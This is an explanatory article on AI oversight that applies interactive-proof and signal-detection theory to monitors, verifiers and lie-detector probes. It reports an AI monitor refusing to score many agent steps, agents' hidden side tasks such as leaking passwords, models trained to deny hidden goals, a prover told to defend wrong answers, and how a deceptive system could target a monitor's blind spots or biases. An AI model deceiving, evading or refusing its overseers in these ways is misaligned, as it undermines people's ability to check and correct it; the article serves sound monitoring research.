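# Trading completeness against soundness in AI oversight

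## The two errors an overseer can make

AI oversight is the practice of checking what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it. The overseer, which can be a person, another AI model, or a pipeline of both, accepts or rejects each output. It can mistakenly reject an output that was correct and honest (a false rejection) or accept one that was wrong or deceptive (a false acceptance). An overseer that becomes stricter without becoming better informed makes fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. Anyone who designs a check therefore has to decide how much of one mistake to tolerate to avoid the other.

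Mathematics is a clean example because experts can usually settle afterwards who was right. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions and recruited specialists to referee the answers. Problem 5 was to determine whether a certain equation with random noise can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The three mathematicians who posed it needed four to five weeks to prove that it cannot. ProofCouncil returned a proof that all three referees rated essentially flawless, although it took a different route from the human solution and left some notation undefined. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro returned a proof labelled complete. It got the easier half right but then misquoted a theorem, stating that a property holds everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. All three referees recommended rejection, and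 the editors noted that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

A mathematician from a neighbouring field, who could not have produced either proof, might reject the good one because it is unfamiliar and roughly written, or accept the bad one because every step looks like the sort of thing specialists cite. The author's confidence is little help. Scientific American reported that in the organisers' own trials of the project's first batch of problems, from February 2026, AI systems wrote confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. AI companies can misjudge proofs too. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the company first thought its model's proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary and further analysis by the community.

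### Completeness and soundness

The standard names for the two virtues an overseer needs come from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, described an exchange between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. The prover wants to convince the verifier of a claim. Both may flip coins, and they send messages back and forth until the verifier accepts or rejects. Two conditions make this a proof system:

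- If the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with high probability.
- If the claim is false, the verifier accepts with only low probability, whatever the prover does.

In *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, Vadhan (2007) calls the conditions by their usual names, completeness and soundness, and sets the bounds at 2/3 and 1/3. The exact bounds matter little, because repeating the exchange and taking a majority vote pushes them towards 1 and 0.

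In one of Vadhan's examples, a weak verifier tests a claim it could not work out alone. The prover claims that two graphs (sets of points, some joined by lines) are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which graph the shuffled copy came from. If the graphs are different, a powerful prover can always tell, so the verifier accepts every time. If they are the same graph under different labels, the copy could equally have come from either, so any prover can only guess, and the verifier wrongly accepts half the time.

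In oversight, completeness is the probability that the overseer accepts a correct, honest output, and soundness is the probability that it rejects a wrong or deceptive one. In the graph example, completeness is 1 and soundness is 1/2 for a single round.

Completeness has to hold only for an honest prover, while soundness has to hold against every prover, which is why Vadhan calls it a "security" property. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that when a claim is false, nobody has to convince the verifier that it is false. A rejected claim is therefore one that the prover failed to establish, and it may still be true. For example, ChatGPT's answer to problem 5 was a bad proof of a true theorem. The referees had to judge whether the text proved the theorem.

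The classical theory of interactive proofs assumes a verifier who carries out every check without error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, rebuild the theory with a large language model (LLM) as the prover and a fallible human as the verifier. They call a review certified when it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. Their running example is a conference organiser who checks an AI-written timetable by testing one of its J requirements, chosen at random. A timetable with a clash fails such a check with probability at least 1/J, however the model argues. With 200 requirements and a single clash, one check misses the clash 199 times out of 200. A good timetable can also fail if the model cites the wrong record or the organiser misreads the right one. The organiser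 therefore accepts a timetable only when the passed checks add up to a threshold fixed beforehand.

Their δ limits the error on each false claim, whatever strategy the model uses. Most published figures on AI overseers are instead averages over a set of outputs, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a good average can hide systematic failures. Both kinds of figure are called soundness, but the average is weaker.

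### Threshold, base rate and the names other fields use

Most overseers first judge how suspicious an output is, then decide whether to reject it. If a suspicion score summarises the evidence against an output, the threshold is the score at or above which the overseer rejects it. The First Proof referees used a coarse score with four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, and reject. Submissions in the first two grades passed. The organisers told referees who were unsure whether a revision was minor to ask themselves if they would trust a competent mathematician to make the repair without anyone reviewing it. Of 39 submissions, 17 passed. If the editors had accepted only essentially flawless work, 5 would have passed, and they would have rejected 12 more that were sound or easily repaired. Accepting major revisions would have raised the number of passes to 20, including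 3 submissions with serious gaps. Engineers plot this tradeoff for every possible threshold as an ROC curve.

The base rate is the share of outputs that are bad before any check. By the editors' standard, it was 22 out of 39 here, or 56%. Someone auditing an AI agent as it works faces a much lower rate. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects such an auditor to see data that is "nearly all fine" and to find it hard to stay attentive.

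Researchers in other fields encountered the same problem earlier and use different terms for its parts. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. When the theory is applied to oversight, the bad output is the signal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of five language models judging compliance cases, uses the theory's terms "hit rate" and "decision criterion". The monitoring terms in the table follow Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a classifier that decides whether a coding agent's next action may run.

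| Oversight | Interactive proofs | Signal detection | Medical testing | AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness (accepts the good) | Completeness | Correct-rejection rate | Specificity | 1 − false-positive rate |
| Soundness (rejects the bad) | 1 − soundness error | Hit rate | Sensitivity | Recall, or 1 − false-negative rate |
| False rejection | Completeness error | False alarm | False positive | Benign action blocked |
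| False acceptance | Soundness error | Miss | False negative | Dangerous action let through |
| Threshold | Acceptance rule | Decision criterion | Cut-off | Flagging threshold |
| Base rate | No counterpart: the bounds hold claim by claim | Signal probability | Prevalence | Share of actions that are bad |

Some authors use "soundness" to mean the error rate itself. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) study protocols in which two AI models argue before a weaker judge. They define a protocol with "completeness c and soundness s", where s is an upper bound on the chance that the judge accepts a false claim. Their ideal protocol has c = 1 and s = 0. Zhang and colleagues likewise call δ the "target soundness". A soundness of 0.01 in either work is a soundness of at least 0.99 in the table's sense.

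The word "positive" causes similar confusion. Medical tests count disease as positive, so a monitor modelled on one counts a bad action as positive, as Anthropic does. Researchers who build a model to pick out correct answers may instead count a correct answer as positive. A "false positive" is then a wrong answer that the model accepted, and sensitivity and specificity are swapped. Readers can tell which error a rate measures from its denominator, because a false-acceptance rate divides by the number of bad outputs and a false-rejection rate divides by the number of good ones.

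### A table of counts

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them bad, and an overseer with 90% completeness and 80% soundness checks them all.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 855 | 95 (false rejections) | 950 |
| Bad outputs | 10 (false acceptances) | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

The overseer is right about 855 + 40 = 895 outputs, an accuracy of 89.5%. An overseer that rejects nothing is right about the 950 good outputs and wrong about the 50 bad ones, so its accuracy is 95%, even though the first overseer catches four in five bad outputs. Accuracy is misleading here because it counts both errors together, so the more common kind of output dominates the score. If 500 of the 1,000 outputs were bad, rejecting nothing would score 50%. Completeness and soundness are each calculated within a single row, so they do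 not depend on the proportion of bad outputs in this way.

The opposite policy, rejecting everything, is just as easy to follow and just as useless. It gives an overseer perfect soundness but zero completeness. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) tested an automated guard that ended up close to this extreme. On 125 agent actions, many of them ambiguous or adversarial, the guard could bring missed dangers down to 0% only with a false-alarm rate of about 100%, which in practice meant passing nearly every decision to a human.

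Filling in such a table also requires someone who can tell which outputs were bad. Specialists generally can for a proof, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) stresses that many research questions depend on judgements about which experts disagree, such as how much weight an experiment deserves. In the guard study, a "pragmatic" reviewer persona labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe and a "cautious" one only 45, so the base rate depends on who does the labelling.

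### What each error costs

Whether 10 false acceptances and 95 false rejections make a good result depends on what happens next. Three deployments mark out the range.

The first case is a drafting assistant whose user rereads everything. If the overseer passes a bad paragraph, the user finds it a minute later and fixes it. If it blocks a good one, the user waits for another draft. The two errors do similar harm, and the 95 needless redrafts are probably the larger nuisance. This holds only while the user rereads everything, and users stop doing that as documents grow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and having an expert carefully read every AI-written draft would be prohibitively expensive.

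When a user can revert a coding agent's changes, a false acceptance causes more work than a false rejection, because somebody has to notice the fault, trace it and roll it back. Anthropic lets its coding agent, Claude Code, edit files inside a project without asking the classifier because version control keeps those edits open to review. When the classifier blocks a harmless action elsewhere, the only consequence is usually a single retry. But people can only revert faults they have noticed, and AISI observes that people who judge AI-written code may be unable to tell from reading it how it will run.

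The last case is an agent that can take irreversible actions, such as sending data outside a company or deleting the only copy of a database. Here one of the 10 false acceptances may do more harm than all 95 false rejections combined. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm from 0 to 10. A fully reversible act such as overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

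The ratio of the harm from a false acceptance to the harm from a false rejection therefore ranges from about one for the drafting assistant to enormous for the irreversible agent. This ratio depends more on the action than on the product, so an agent can move from the second case to the third within one session. Anthropic's incident log for its own coding agents includes deleted remote branches, an engineer's access token uploaded to an internal cluster, and attempted changes to a production database.

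### Wrong answers and deceptive ones

A monitor that lets a dangerous action through has made a false acceptance, whether the agent was mistaken or lying. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take such an action: it is overeager, it misunderstands the situation, someone has planted instructions in what it reads, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. The defence in all four cases is to block the action.

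The reason for an error greatly affects what the count can predict, because honest mistakes occur regardless of the overseer, but a deceptive system takes the overseer into account when it chooses its output. Suppose the overseer in the table catches 80% of honest mistakes. A system that knew which kinds of error made up the other 20% could make only those, and soundness against that system would be close to zero. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them, and a prover could exploit any of these biases. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the classifier so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier to give approval.

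It can be hard to tell from the output alone which kind of error one is looking at. The First Proof referees repeatedly found solutions that explained routine steps in meticulous detail and rushed through the hardest one. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed to quote a theorem from an earlier paper. The theorem was essentially equivalent to the one it had been asked to prove, and the paper does not contain it. Abouzaid and colleagues call this a hallucination, and nothing in their results suggests an intent to mislead. But a system trying to get a false proof past a tired referee would have good reason to write it in much the same way.

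## How moving the threshold trades one error for the other

The First Proof editors could have changed the number of accepted submissions from 17 to 5 or 20 by moving the pass mark, without anyone reading a proof more carefully. Signal detection theory separates two quantities that are easy to confuse: how well an overseer distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, and how much suspicion the overseer needs before rejecting an output.

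### Two overlapping distributions

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, introduce the model with a test for glaucoma. In their illustration, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 units and diseased eyes between 10 and 50. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above misses the diseased eyes below that cut-off and misdiagnoses some healthy eyes above it. Lowering the cut-off to 20 catches more glaucoma but also misdiagnoses more healthy eyes. No cut-off can classify every eye correctly, because readings between 10 and 40 can come from either kind.

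For an AI overseer, the suspicion score takes the place of eye pressure. The simplest version of the model assumes that the scores of good outputs follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of bad outputs follow a bell curve of the same width, centred a distance d′ further up the scale. The overseer rejects every output whose score reaches the threshold t. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the four outcomes have these probabilities:

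- The overseer accepts a good output with probability Φ(t), its completeness.
- It rejects a good output with probability 1 − Φ(t), its false-rejection rate.
- It rejects a bad output with probability Φ(d′ − t), its soundness.
- It accepts a bad output with probability 1 − Φ(d′ − t), its false-acceptance rate.

Only a larger d′ can improve completeness or soundness without harming the other.

Nobody sees the bell curves directly. What an evaluator can count is how often the overseer rejected good outputs and bad ones, and the function z, the inverse of Φ, converts those rates back into positions on the score axis. In the model, z(soundness) equals d′ − t and z(false-rejection rate) equals −t. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

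d′ = z(soundness) − z(false-rejection rate)

Psychologists write the same formula with "hit rate" and "false-alarm rate". A second formula gives the criterion, c, which measures how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the two curves:

c = −½ × [z(soundness) + z(false-rejection rate)] = t − d′/2

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies both formulas to language models that must decide when to act. At c = 0 the two error rates are equal, and an overseer with a negative c rejects on weaker evidence. Psychologists call an observer with a positive c "conservative", meaning slow to report a signal. The term can mislead here, because an overseer who is slow to report bad outputs is lenient.

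The overseer in the earlier table of counts had 90% completeness and 80% soundness. Its d′ is therefore 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. If its threshold moves while its d′ stays the same, the model predicts these results:

| Threshold t | Criterion c | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | −0.58 | 68% | 95% |
| 1.28 | 0.22 | 90% | 80% |
| 2.33 | 1.26 | 99% | 42% |
| 3.09 | 2.03 | 99.9% | 17% |

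With 950 good outputs and 50 bad ones, moving from the second row to the first cuts false acceptances from 10 to 2 or 3 but raises false rejections from 95 to about 300.

The formulas can also show when two results differ only in caution. Swets and colleagues imagine a radiologist who acts on a mammogram once the probability of cancer reaches 5%, and who finds 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 20% of healthy women. With a threshold of 2%, the radiologist finds 95% of cancers but wrongly flags 50% of healthy women. The first pair of rates gives a d′ of 1.68 and the second 1.64, so the extra detections come from the lower threshold, not better reading of the images. *Beyond Accuracy* uses d′ and c to state competing predictions about AI overseers. A long record of apparently careful steps might make flaws harder for them to catch, which would lower d′, or it might make them more suspicious of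 all work, good and bad, which would make c more negative.

The formulas fail for an overseer that makes no errors of one kind, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of visual perception, avoids this problem by adding half a count to the relevant cell.

### Two verifiers on the same questions

Zhang and colleagues simulated their proof-like reviews with a second language model in the human's place. A prover model answers a question and lists claims in support. The verifier model can accept, reject, or challenge the weakest part, and the prover can reply with more support or a new answer. In the counts below, an initial answer is accepted only if the verifier accepted it and the prover never changed it. The questions are the 198 in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Applying the two formulas to the published counts,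 with a false answer as the thing to detect, gives:

| | Haiku 4.5 checking Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini checking GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted | 101 of 151 (66.9%) | 83 of 153 (54.2%) |
| False answers accepted | 7 of 47 (14.9%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |
| z(soundness) | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| z(false-rejection rate) | −0.44 | −0.11 |
| d′ | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| c | −0.30 | −0.80 |

GPT-5.4-mini is the stricter verifier, rejecting 46% of the true answers against Haiku's 33%. It also has the higher d′, so strictness only partly explains why it accepts fewer false answers. If Haiku kept its d′ of 1.48 but rejected 46% of true answers, it would accept about 8.5% of false ones under the signal-detection model. That would close more than half of the gap between the two verifiers' rates of accepting false answers.

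The difference in d′ depends on only a few answers, though. If GPT-5.4-mini had accepted four false answers instead of two, its d′ would have been 1.45, slightly below Haiku's. There is stronger evidence that GPT-5.4-mini is stricter, because the gap in c is more than twice its standard error, while the gap in d′ is smaller than its standard error. Zhang and colleagues also caution that each pairing changes both the prover and the verifier, so GPT-5.4's mistakes may have been easier to spot than Sonnet's. In a third pairing, the Gemini prover gave only 8 false answers, which they consider too few for a stable estimate.

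A verifier's d′ also depends on the task. On 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 134 of Sonnet's 417 false answers (32%) but only 24 of its 96 true ones (25%). These rates give a d′ of about −0.2, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When d′ is zero, moving the threshold changes how many answers the verifier accepts but not the share of accepted answers that are right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check difficult claims, and so challenged only those it partly understood. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked GPT-5.5's answers and accepted 73% of the true ones and 37% of the false ones, for a d′ of 0.96.

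So far, the prover gave false answers while trying to be right. In two further GPQA tests, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku was not told about this instruction. In the first test, it accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. In the second, Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, and Haiku accepted 18. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.31).

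Haiku rejected 91–94% of deliberate falsehoods but only 85% of ordinary mistakes. This is probably because the 47 ordinary mistakes came from questions hard enough that Sonnet got them wrong, whereas the deceptive tests used all 198 questions, including many that Haiku may have been able to answer unaided. Zhang and colleagues stress that the tests cover only two deceptive strategies and don't establish a limit on what a more inventive deceiver could achieve.

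### The ROC curve and the area under it

Each GPQA verifier has one pair of error rates, which gives one point on its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The horizontal axis shows the false-rejection rate and the vertical axis shows soundness. An overseer that rejects nothing sits in the lower left corner, and one that rejects everything sits in the upper right. An overseer that guesses falls on the diagonal between them. Which point on the curve to choose depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on the base rate, which the next section discusses.

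Drawing the curve requires graded judgements. In *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, Metz (1979) recommends that radiologists rate their confidence on a scale such as 1 to 5, because rereading every image at several levels of caution is impractical. In a simulated example with 50 diseased and 60 healthy cases, counting only 5s as positive detects 44% of the diseased cases and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy ones. Counting 4s as well raises these rates to 68% and 5%, and adding 3s raises them to 78% and 18%. A scale with N grades yields N − 1 useful points on the curve, so a verifier that only accepts or rejects yields one.

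The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) summarizes the plot in a single number. Swets and colleagues explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen bad output has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If the two bell curves have equal widths, the AUC is Φ(d′/√2), so the overseer with a d′ of 2.12 has an AUC of 0.93.

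Neither the threshold nor the base rate affects the AUC, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. For the same reason, it doesn't show where an overseer has set its threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that two models with identical AUCs can have very different criteria and need different remedies, and one may only need a new threshold.

### Why the low end of the curve matters

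The AUC averages over false-rejection rates from 0 to 100%. Most of that range is useless to a monitor that checks every step of a coding agent, because even a 10% rate would stop one harmless step in ten. Detectors with the same AUC can behave very differently at the low rates such a monitor needs. The table shows the soundness of three hypothetical detectors, all with an AUC of 0.93. They differ only in how widely the scores of bad outputs spread compared with the scores of good ones.

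| False-rejection rate | Bad scores spread twice as widely | Equal spread | Bad scores spread half as widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 85% | 80% | 79% |
| 1% | 70% | 42% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 55% | 17% | 0.2% |

At a 10% false-rejection rate, the detectors catch nearly the same share of bad outputs. At 0.1%, the first still catches more than half of them, while the last catches about one in 400. The first does better because its scores for bad outputs are spread widely, so many are higher than almost any good output's score. The last detector's scores are spread narrowly, so nearly all bad outputs look only moderately suspicious. At 30% the ranking reverses, so the curves cross. Metz advises judging crossing curves by the part where the decision-maker will have to operate.

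Privacy researchers ran into this problem with membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argued for reporting how much an attack detects at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and for drawing ROC curves on a logarithmic scale so that results at low rates are visible. At 0.1%, one existing attack detected nothing. *ImpMIA* (2025) later compared two attacks with AUCs of about 0.81 on the same image dataset and found that one of them failed at low false-positive rates.

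AI monitors show the same pattern. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ordinary computing tasks and, in some runs, a hidden side task such as leaking passwords. They compared text-reading monitors with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On one set of steps by the agent Qwen3.5-397B, a Claude Haiku 5.5 monitor and a probe had nearly equal AUCs (0.976 and 0.980). But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor flagged 35% of the steps taken after the side task began, while the probe flagged 73%.

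### Lie detectors at a fixed rate

A fixed low false-positive rate is informative only if the threshold produces that rate. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe and could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The described method scores each response by its average over tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and sets the threshold so that 1% of honest responses exceed it. The code instead took the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across responses. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, detection on the role-playing test set fell to 73.2%. The correction did not change the probe or its ROC curve, only which point on the curve was labelled "1%".

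Cooney and colleagues then tested detectors on newer models. When they instructed 31 models to lie, detection tended to improve with the model's capability. They also trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief or goal and deny it when asked. For the 2025-style probe, median balanced accuracy (the average of completeness and soundness) fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on the 13 trained models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75.

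The position of the threshold may explain much of that difference. Under the equal-width model, an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95. Such a detector catches under a tenth of lies and has a balanced accuracy of 0.54 when the threshold is set at a 1% false-rejection rate, but it would reach 0.68 with the threshold midway between the two curves. The probe could apparently still separate lies from honest answers to some extent, but little of this ability showed at a threshold calibrated to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot answers. A judge model that read the liars' written reasoning did better, at 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that showed up in the reasoning.

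Results from October 2026 are more encouraging. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Five had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.997, two were just above 0.8, and one was at 0.63. They argue that the model at 0.63 may not believe, in that context, that it has the hidden goal. The model they trained themselves promoted a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers only. At a 2% false-positive rate, a probe caught 94% of its denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. They suggest that the model's persona for free users does not "believe" it has the goal.

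SHADE-Arena is another simulated environment, in which agents carry out hidden side tasks. The best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 73% of the relevant steps there at a 1% false-alarm rate, 83% at 2% and 94% at 5%. These figures are somewhat optimistic for deployment, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to score it. A company running a monitor has to choose the threshold before it sees new work, and the false-alarm rate on that work may differ. Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

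How well a detector works also depends on the kind of lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated responses that followed an instruction to deceive from spontaneous deception. AUCs were between 0.90 and 1.00 for instructed deception and between 0.53 and 0.72 for spontaneous deception. Only 271 of 2,979 deceptive responses from the smaller model were spontaneous, and 122 of 2,928 from the larger one, so a single AUC over all of them would mostly reflect instructed deception, which is easier to detect. Metz warned of the same problem in medicine, where the ROC curve depends on the mix of patients if early disease is harder to detect than advanced disease.

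### Where the model strains

The formula for d′ assumes that good and bad scores have equal spread. If the spreads differ, the d′ calculated from one pair of error rates changes with the threshold. The detector in the earlier table whose bad scores are twice as spread out as its good ones appears to have a d′ of 2.3 at a 10% false-rejection rate and 3.2 at 0.1%. The two GPQA verifiers had different operating points, so unequal spread could also explain their apparent difference in discrimination. If the scores of false answers were half as spread out as those of true ones, a single ROC curve would pass through both verifiers' results.

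The usual remedy is to estimate the ratio of the two spreads as well. Plotting z(soundness) against z(false-rejection rate) turns the ROC curve of two normal distributions into a straight line whose slope is the spread of the good scores divided by the spread of the bad ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* recommends this version for language models because the ratio shows how variably a model represents correct and incorrect answers. Estimating the slope requires at least two points, so accept-or-reject verdicts at a single threshold are not enough.

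Scores may not follow a normal distribution. Metz concedes that nobody can prove that they do, even for idealised experiments, though curves that assume normality fit much of the data on human judgements well. But a good fit in the middle of the distribution is weak evidence about its tails, and performance at a 0.1% false-rejection rate depends on the tails. It is therefore safer to measure performance at that rate directly than to extrapolate from d′.

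Language models that act as judges also tend to give the same few scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked their text-reading monitors for a suspicion score from 0 to 100. In the password-leaking environment, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the maximum score, or had its request blocked, on 4.6% to 11.9% of harmless steps. Even with the threshold at 100, it therefore exceeds a 1% limit on false alarms, and any higher threshold flags nothing. Its AUC was still between 0.92 and 0.96. Another monitor, Nemotron-3 Ultra checking its own work, narrowly exceeded the limit because it gave 1.03% of harmless steps a score of 100.

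Refusals cause a similar problem. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to score about half of one agent's harmful steps and about 5% of its harmless ones. Counting refusals as "not suspicious" puts Opus's AUC at or below chance, so Hollinsworth and colleagues counted them as maximum suspicion. Because about 5% of harmless steps then get the highest score, Opus also has no usable threshold at a 1% false-positive rate.

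The model treats discrimination and the criterion as independent, which is only roughly true for language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) tried to shift models' bias towards one answer without changing the evidence. The criterion moved as intended, but discrimination (d′) also changed, by an average of 0.14 and in no consistent direction. Reordering the answer options moved the criterion by an average of 0.78, more than the 0.5 gap between the two GPQA verifiers. A developer who rewords a judge's prompt may therefore move its threshold unintentionally, and would need to measure both error rates again.

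## Setting the threshold from costs and base rates

One way to choose a point on the ROC curve is to find the one where the overseer's errors cost least on average.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose an overseer has examined an output and thinks it is bad with probability p. Let C_FA be the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the output has an expected cost of p × C_FA, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FR. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when:

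p > C_FR / (C_FR + C_FA)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the overseer should reject anything more likely to be bad than good. If a false acceptance is nine times as harmful as a false rejection, the overseer should reject anything with more than a 10% chance of being bad. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses this rule to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the standard allocation sequence.

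The probability p already includes the base rate, π. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an output is bad are the odds before anyone looked, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is from a bad output than from a good one. The rule can therefore also be written as:

reject when the likelihood ratio > ((1 − π)/π) × (C_FR/C_FA)

Signal detection researchers call the right-hand side β. If 1% of outputs are bad and a false acceptance does 20 times as much harm as a false rejection, β is 99/20, or about 5. The overseer should then reject an output only if a bad output is at least five times as likely as a good one to produce the evidence.

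β is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best point. The slope is the rise in soundness divided by the rise in the false-rejection rate as the overseer lowers its threshold slightly. Only outputs right at the threshold change sides, so the slope equals their likelihood ratio. If soundness rises by ΔS, the overseer saves π × C_FA × ΔS per output, and if the false-rejection rate rises by ΔF, it loses (1 − π) × C_FR × ΔF. Lowering the threshold pays as long as ΔS/ΔF is greater than β, so the overseer should stop where the two are equal. Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for detecting electronic signals.

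With the two equal-width bell curves described earlier, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the suspicion score, and the best threshold is:

t = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

If the widths differ, the likelihood ratio can fall again at extreme scores, and a single cut-off may not be the best rule.

The cost of each error is how much more the wrong decision costs than the right one. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) illustrates this with 1991 estimates for lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159 and a caught case cost $4,361, so the miss added $1,798. A false alarm cost $168 and correctly clearing a healthy person cost $63, so the false alarm added $105. The cost ratio is therefore about 17, whereas dividing $6,159 by $168 would give 37. Similarly, someone who rejects a bad AI draft still has to get another one, so C_FA is the harm of using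 the bad draft minus the cost of replacing it.

### What high stakes do to the threshold

Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 2, and 1% of the outputs it checks are bad. The formula gives these thresholds:

| Cost ratio (C_FA/C_FR) | Reject if the chance of being bad exceeds | Threshold t | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
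| 10,000 | 0.01% | −1.31 | 99.95% | 90% |

A check is useful to the extent that it costs less than the two policies that need no check, accepting everything and rejecting everything. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 outputs are bad, and costs are counted in units of one false rejection. At a cost ratio of 100, accepting everything costs 100,000, rejecting everything costs 99,000, and using the overseer in the table costs about 31,600. At a cost ratio of 10,000, rejecting everything still costs 99,000 and using the overseer costs about 94,300, a saving of only about 5%, even though the overseer still does almost all the work of checking.

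The overseer needs very strong evidence to accept an output. Before it looks, the odds that an output is good are 99 to 1. With a cost ratio of 10,000, it can accept only when those odds reach 10,000 to 1, so it needs evidence about 100 times as probable from a good output as from a bad one. At a d′ of 2, only about one good output in ten provides evidence that strong.

At the same cost ratio of 10,000, a better overseer with a d′ of 4 would, at its best threshold, reject about 20% of good outputs and catch 99.9% of bad ones, for a total cost of about 27,700. For the best threshold to reject only 1% of good outputs, the overseer would need a d′ of about 6.2.

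Few tests come close to that. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns list published values of d′ for other diagnostic tasks: about 0.8 for eyewitness identification of faces, 1.5 for forecasts of rain in Chicago, 1.6 to 1.8 for cervical cancer testing and 2.0 for a common prostate cancer test. They note that values of 3 or more are rare. The two GPQA verifiers, at 1.5 and 1.8, are in the usual range. When the stakes are high enough, therefore, an ordinary overseer's threshold mostly determines how much good work it rejects. Rejecting less good work requires better evidence, such as a test that runs the code or an expert who checks the proof. If the harm of a false acceptance has no upper limit, the rule rejects everything.

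AI code reviewers reach the point of accepting nothing at a much lower cost ratio. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on software patches, half of which had failed an archived set of tests. They calibrated each reviewer's estimate of the chance of failure, combined it with a score from a separate monitor, and applied the expected-cost rule in code. With equal costs, the pipelines accepted 58–68% of patches. When a false acceptance cost ten times as much as a false rejection, the rule required a patch to be at least 91% likely to pass, and the pipelines accepted none because no estimate was that high. The monitor's error rates on the test patches correspond to a d′ of only about 0.5. Kudum and colleagues caution that real pull requests don't fail half the time, so the acceptance rates would differ in practice.

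### Thresholds that nobody adjusted

Many organisations use thresholds that nobody has derived from costs or base rates. Swets (1992) argued this in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, using HIV blood tests and inspections for flaws in aircraft as examples.

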